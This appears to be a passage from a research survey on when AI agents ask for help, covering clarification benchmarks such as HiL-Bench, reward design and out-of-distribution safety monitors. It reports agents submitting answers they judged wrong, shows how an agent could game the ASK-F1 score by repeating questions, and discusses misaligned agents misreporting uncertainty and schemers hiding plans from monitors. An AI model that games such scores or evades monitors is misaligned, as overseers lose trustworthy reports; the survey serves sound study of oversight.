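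The models also seldom acted on their uncertainty. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7%. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports a similar gap in question answering. Models could recognize ambiguous questions when told to judge them, but rarely asked for clarification when told to answer them. Giving them retrieved documents made them ask even less often, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The paper suggests that training rewards answers people rate as helpful, which doesn't always encourage models to admit uncertainty.

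An agent can also express doubt without asking a question and let the user decide whether to step in. Poelitz and colleagues showed recorded moves to 210 people. Those who saw only the model's usual message accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt on exactly the wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones. Targeting doubt this way requires already knowing which moves are wrong. When the researchers used the model's own beliefs to decide where to express doubt, the warnings could do more harm than good.

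An agent built from several components can also lose information about its uncertainty when one component passes its output to another. For example, one component may choose a search query and another may read the results. The second component sees the query but not that the first nearly chose a different one. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes passing along a representation of the first component's uncertainty, taken from its internal activity. In the paper's experiments, probes on the hidden layers of a small model could predict how much its answers would vary in meaning if it answered repeatedly. Such probes can miss errors, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer shows no variation. They also require access to internal activity, which most commercial interfaces don't provide.

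### Detecting unfamiliar conversations

Developers rarely publish the training data of language models, so researchers who test OOD detectors on these models can't be sure that their test cases are unfamiliar to the models. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors on data they controlled.

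They started with *guard models*, language models that estimate whether a conversation between a user and an assistant is unsafe. They trained these on about 85,000 labeled conversations that excluded certain kinds of failure, then tested them on seven of those kinds. They combined the guard model's score with two novelty scores, the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal features and *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. They set each combination's threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations. The table shows the share of conversations flagged by monitors built on a 9-billion-parameter model.

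| Conversations | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both novelty scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Tool use hidden from the user | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of all seven kinds of failure | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

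The novelty scores raised average recall by about 7 percentage points. In another family of models, the best combination with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger used alone. An ensemble of five guard models reached only 37.1% because its members gave very similar scores, as one would expect if they made the same mistakes.

But the detector responded far more to language than to danger. With the Mahalanobis distance, it flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations and almost none of the insecure code. Feng and colleagues point out that a model's features can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training, which may also be how the CoinRun novice's features lost information about the coin. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few strange words in a long exchange hardly change it.

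Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering average recall. Developers can therefore reduce a type of false alarm with little extra data once they have seen it, although someone has to review the first cases.

These results support using novelty scores to send strange conversations to a reviewer, but not to find missing information. "Book me a flight to London" with no date is incomplete but familiar, so its novelty score would give no reason to flag it.

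### HiL-Bench and its hidden gaps

Reinforcement learning needs tasks in which asking for help improves the agent's results. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 such tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They started with software engineering problems and questions about databases that leading models could usually solve, then introduced three to five *blockers* into each. A blocker can be a missing fact, such as the time limit in a request to count "quick pit stops", an ambiguity, such as which countries belong to the Middle East, or a contradiction, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

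The agent can't find the answers in its files, and guessing rarely works. Without a way to ask, the reference models solved at most 5% of the tasks. The agent can send questions to a simulated human, which is another language model with a list of the blockers. If a question targets a blocker, the simulated human gives the agent the missing fact. Otherwise, it replies that the question is irrelevant.

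Most blockers become visible only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions that addressed 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most blockers.

The benchmark's score, *ASK-F1*, combines precision, here the share of questions that target a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers that the agent asks about:

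ASK-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five blockers and the agent asks eight questions, four of which each target a different blocker. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8, and ASK-F1, their harmonic mean, is about 0.62. If the agent needs 50 questions to find the same four blockers, precision falls to 0.08 and ASK-F1 to about 0.15.

When given all the information, the four models in the main test solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. The table shows the results for the database tasks.

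| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it must decide whether to ask | Recall | Precision | ASK-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

The drop is steep partly because one unresolved blocker is enough to make a task fail. An agent that finds each of four blockers with an independent probability of 61% has a 14% chance of finding all four in a single attempt and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which is close to Claude's 39.3%. If the probability per blocker were 90%, the chance over three attempts would be 96%.

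Trinh and colleagues examined more than 3,600 failed runs and describe three patterns:

- The GPT models acted confidently on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing.
- Claude often noticed a problem but did not resolve it. It explored at length and sometimes submitted an answer after concluding that the task was impossible.
- Gemini asked many questions on the database tasks, an average of 6.6 per task, but they were often too broad to get an answer.

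Each pattern needs a different remedy. A lower threshold for asking might help a model that notices gaps, but not one that is sure of its guess. The evidence for the pattern in Claude is weaker than it appears. The most quoted figure, that Claude knowingly submitted a bad answer in 45% of its "alignment" failures, is based on 20 failures in runs where it could not ask. In runs where it could ask, the figure was 40%, also based on 20 failures.

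### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 tasks from one of the two domains at a time. Each question that targeted a blocker earned a reward of 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end of the task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account, reports that ASK-F1 on new tasks rose by 28 percentage points for databases and 17 for software. The share of tasks solved rose too. Training only on database tasks also improved the model's questions about software, and vice versa, but these gains were smaller.

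This training avoids the problem of mastery, in which an agent never learns to ask because it never needs help. But every task in the benchmark has at least three blockers, so an agent could do well by learning to keep asking until it had about four answers. That agent would then ask needless questions when a user's request was complete. Including some complete tasks, as Matsnev did, would reveal this.

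The reward also encourages questions that are unlikely to help. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, while an irrelevant question loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new blocker exceeds 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%. An agent could gain reward by asking even if five of every six questions were irrelevant, a rate few people would welcome in an assistant.

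An agent can raise its ASK-F1 without asking better questions, because precision counts every relevant question, even one that repeats an earlier question. Suppose an agent facing four blockers asks one relevant question and three irrelevant ones, which gives an ASK-F1 of 0.25. If it then rephrases the relevant question twelve times, precision rises from 25% to 81% and ASK-F1 to 0.38, although the agent has learned nothing new. The training reward does penalize repetition. A model could also learn wording that the simulated human accepts but a real one would find unclear. Repeating a question doesn't help solve a task, so the rise in solved tasks suggests that gaming the score was not the main source of the gains.

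Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone, rather than habits specific to one domain. The transfer between domains supports a narrower claim, because both domains contain the same three types of blocker, which annotators created under the same rules, and both use the same simulated human. A stronger test would be to leave contradictions out of training and then check whether the model asks about them. The benchmark also omits other kinds of missing information, such as whether the agent has permission to delete a file.

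Models released since then do much better. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 first at 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, with GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. These appear to be shares of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. The page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.3%, compared with 24% in the paper, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. But the leading score is about twice that of Opus 4.6 on the same page, and is within the range the earlier models reached with full information. Scale Labs doesn't give an ASK-F1 for the new models, so it is unclear how many needless questions they ask.

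Other researchers have trained the decision to ask and the content of the question separately. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) combines a reward for informative questions with a bonus for asking when the request is ambiguous. With only the reward, the model asked useful questions but too few, and with only the bonus, it asked more often but got less information from the answers. The method needs training requests labeled as ambiguous or not, and the researchers tested it only on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate model to ask questions. This raised the average success rate by 3.7% and added about 0.3 steps per task.

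### Trying every option from the same point

None of these rewards directly compares asking with not asking. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, do so by copying a simulated environment at a decision point and trying each available option from there. The agent can ask the user, search for information, make a change it can undo, or make one it can't undo. It then finishes the task in its usual way, and the result receives the score

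success − λ × interaction cost − η × serious error,

where λ and η set the size of the penalties. This estimates the two sides of the ideal rule in the same situation, which ordinary records can't do because they show only the option that the agent chose.

A small model, trained on 3,115 outcomes collected from 1,036 decision points, chooses among the options for a larger agent. It raised the agent's overall score on the ToolSandbox benchmark by up to 0.0575. The small model hands control back to the agent after proposing the same option three times in a row, because the training data shows the effect of a single intervention rather than many.

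Liu and colleagues tried each option only once per decision point, and prove that this can teach the wrong preference. Suppose asking is better than acting by 0.1 in 70% of similar cases and worse by 0.9 in the other 30%. On average asking is worse by 0.2, but their ranking method would favor asking because it is better in most cases. Trying each option several times would reduce the problem.

### One person and many agents

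The help cost of a question also depends on who else is waiting for an answer. Wang and colleagues model several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. Each agent can ask the person, search for the missing fact, or continue with other work.

A failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance, and after two, 14%. An agent with no other work left should search while the chance of success is good and then ask.

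When several agents need answers, no rule that ranks each question only by its own agent's situation is always optimal. Suppose a person answers one question an hour. An urgent agent has two hours of other work it can do while it waits, and it incurs a penalty of 5 for each hour until it finishes. An idle agent needs only its answer, and it incurs a penalty of 1 for each hour it waits. The person should answer the idle agent first, for a total penalty of 1 + 10 = 11 instead of 12, because the urgent agent has other work to do for both hours. Now add a second, identical urgent agent. Answering the idle agent first gives a total penalty of 1 + 10 + 15 = 26, while answering it last gives 10 + 10 + 3 = 23, so the idle agent should now go last even though its own task hasn't changed.

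A fixed threshold on each agent's confidence is a rule of this kind, and it ignores the queue. Wang and colleagues instead calculate how much the agents in each pair would delay each other and use these figures to coordinate all the agents. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% lower than with three standard rules for when to ask. The method assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the system knows how likely a search is to succeed, which a real assistant would have to estimate from experience.

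### Quitting instead of asking

An agent can stop if nobody is available to help. Bonagiri, Plaut and two co-authors tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), partly because it was unclear who should count as the expert for a language-model agent. In the prompt, they told the agent that it could quit, and should if it couldn't rule out harmful consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by 0.03.

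The small loss of helpfulness suggests that the agents did not quit indiscriminately. Without the note, they tended to continue even when there was danger, so some of their recklessness came from not treating quitting as an option. Quitting suits tasks that risk harm better than tasks where the agent lacks a fact, because a single answer could save the work in those.

### Agents that hide their doubt

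All of this assumes that the agent is cooperative. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty, but replies that asking for help is meant to be part of training, not a way to catch an agent that is already misaligned. Developers would design the agent to be uncertain about its true objective, which gives it a reason to ask, since the answers provide information about that objective.

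The reply is sound if training produces that uncertainty, but producing it is difficult, and ordinary training did not do so in the CoinRun novice. Rewarding an agent for asking doesn't solve this by itself, because the agent can learn to ask about missing details while remaining certain of a wrong goal.

If an agent may already be uncooperative, its stated confidence is the least trustworthy signal, because the agent chooses what to report. A separate monitor is harder to fool. Feng and colleagues' best combination caught 51% of the scheming conversations, but the assistant in those conversations had written its plans into its reasoning, which a more careful schemer might not do. Random requests for help, like those in the algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, don't depend on the agent's report if something other than the agent decides when they occur.
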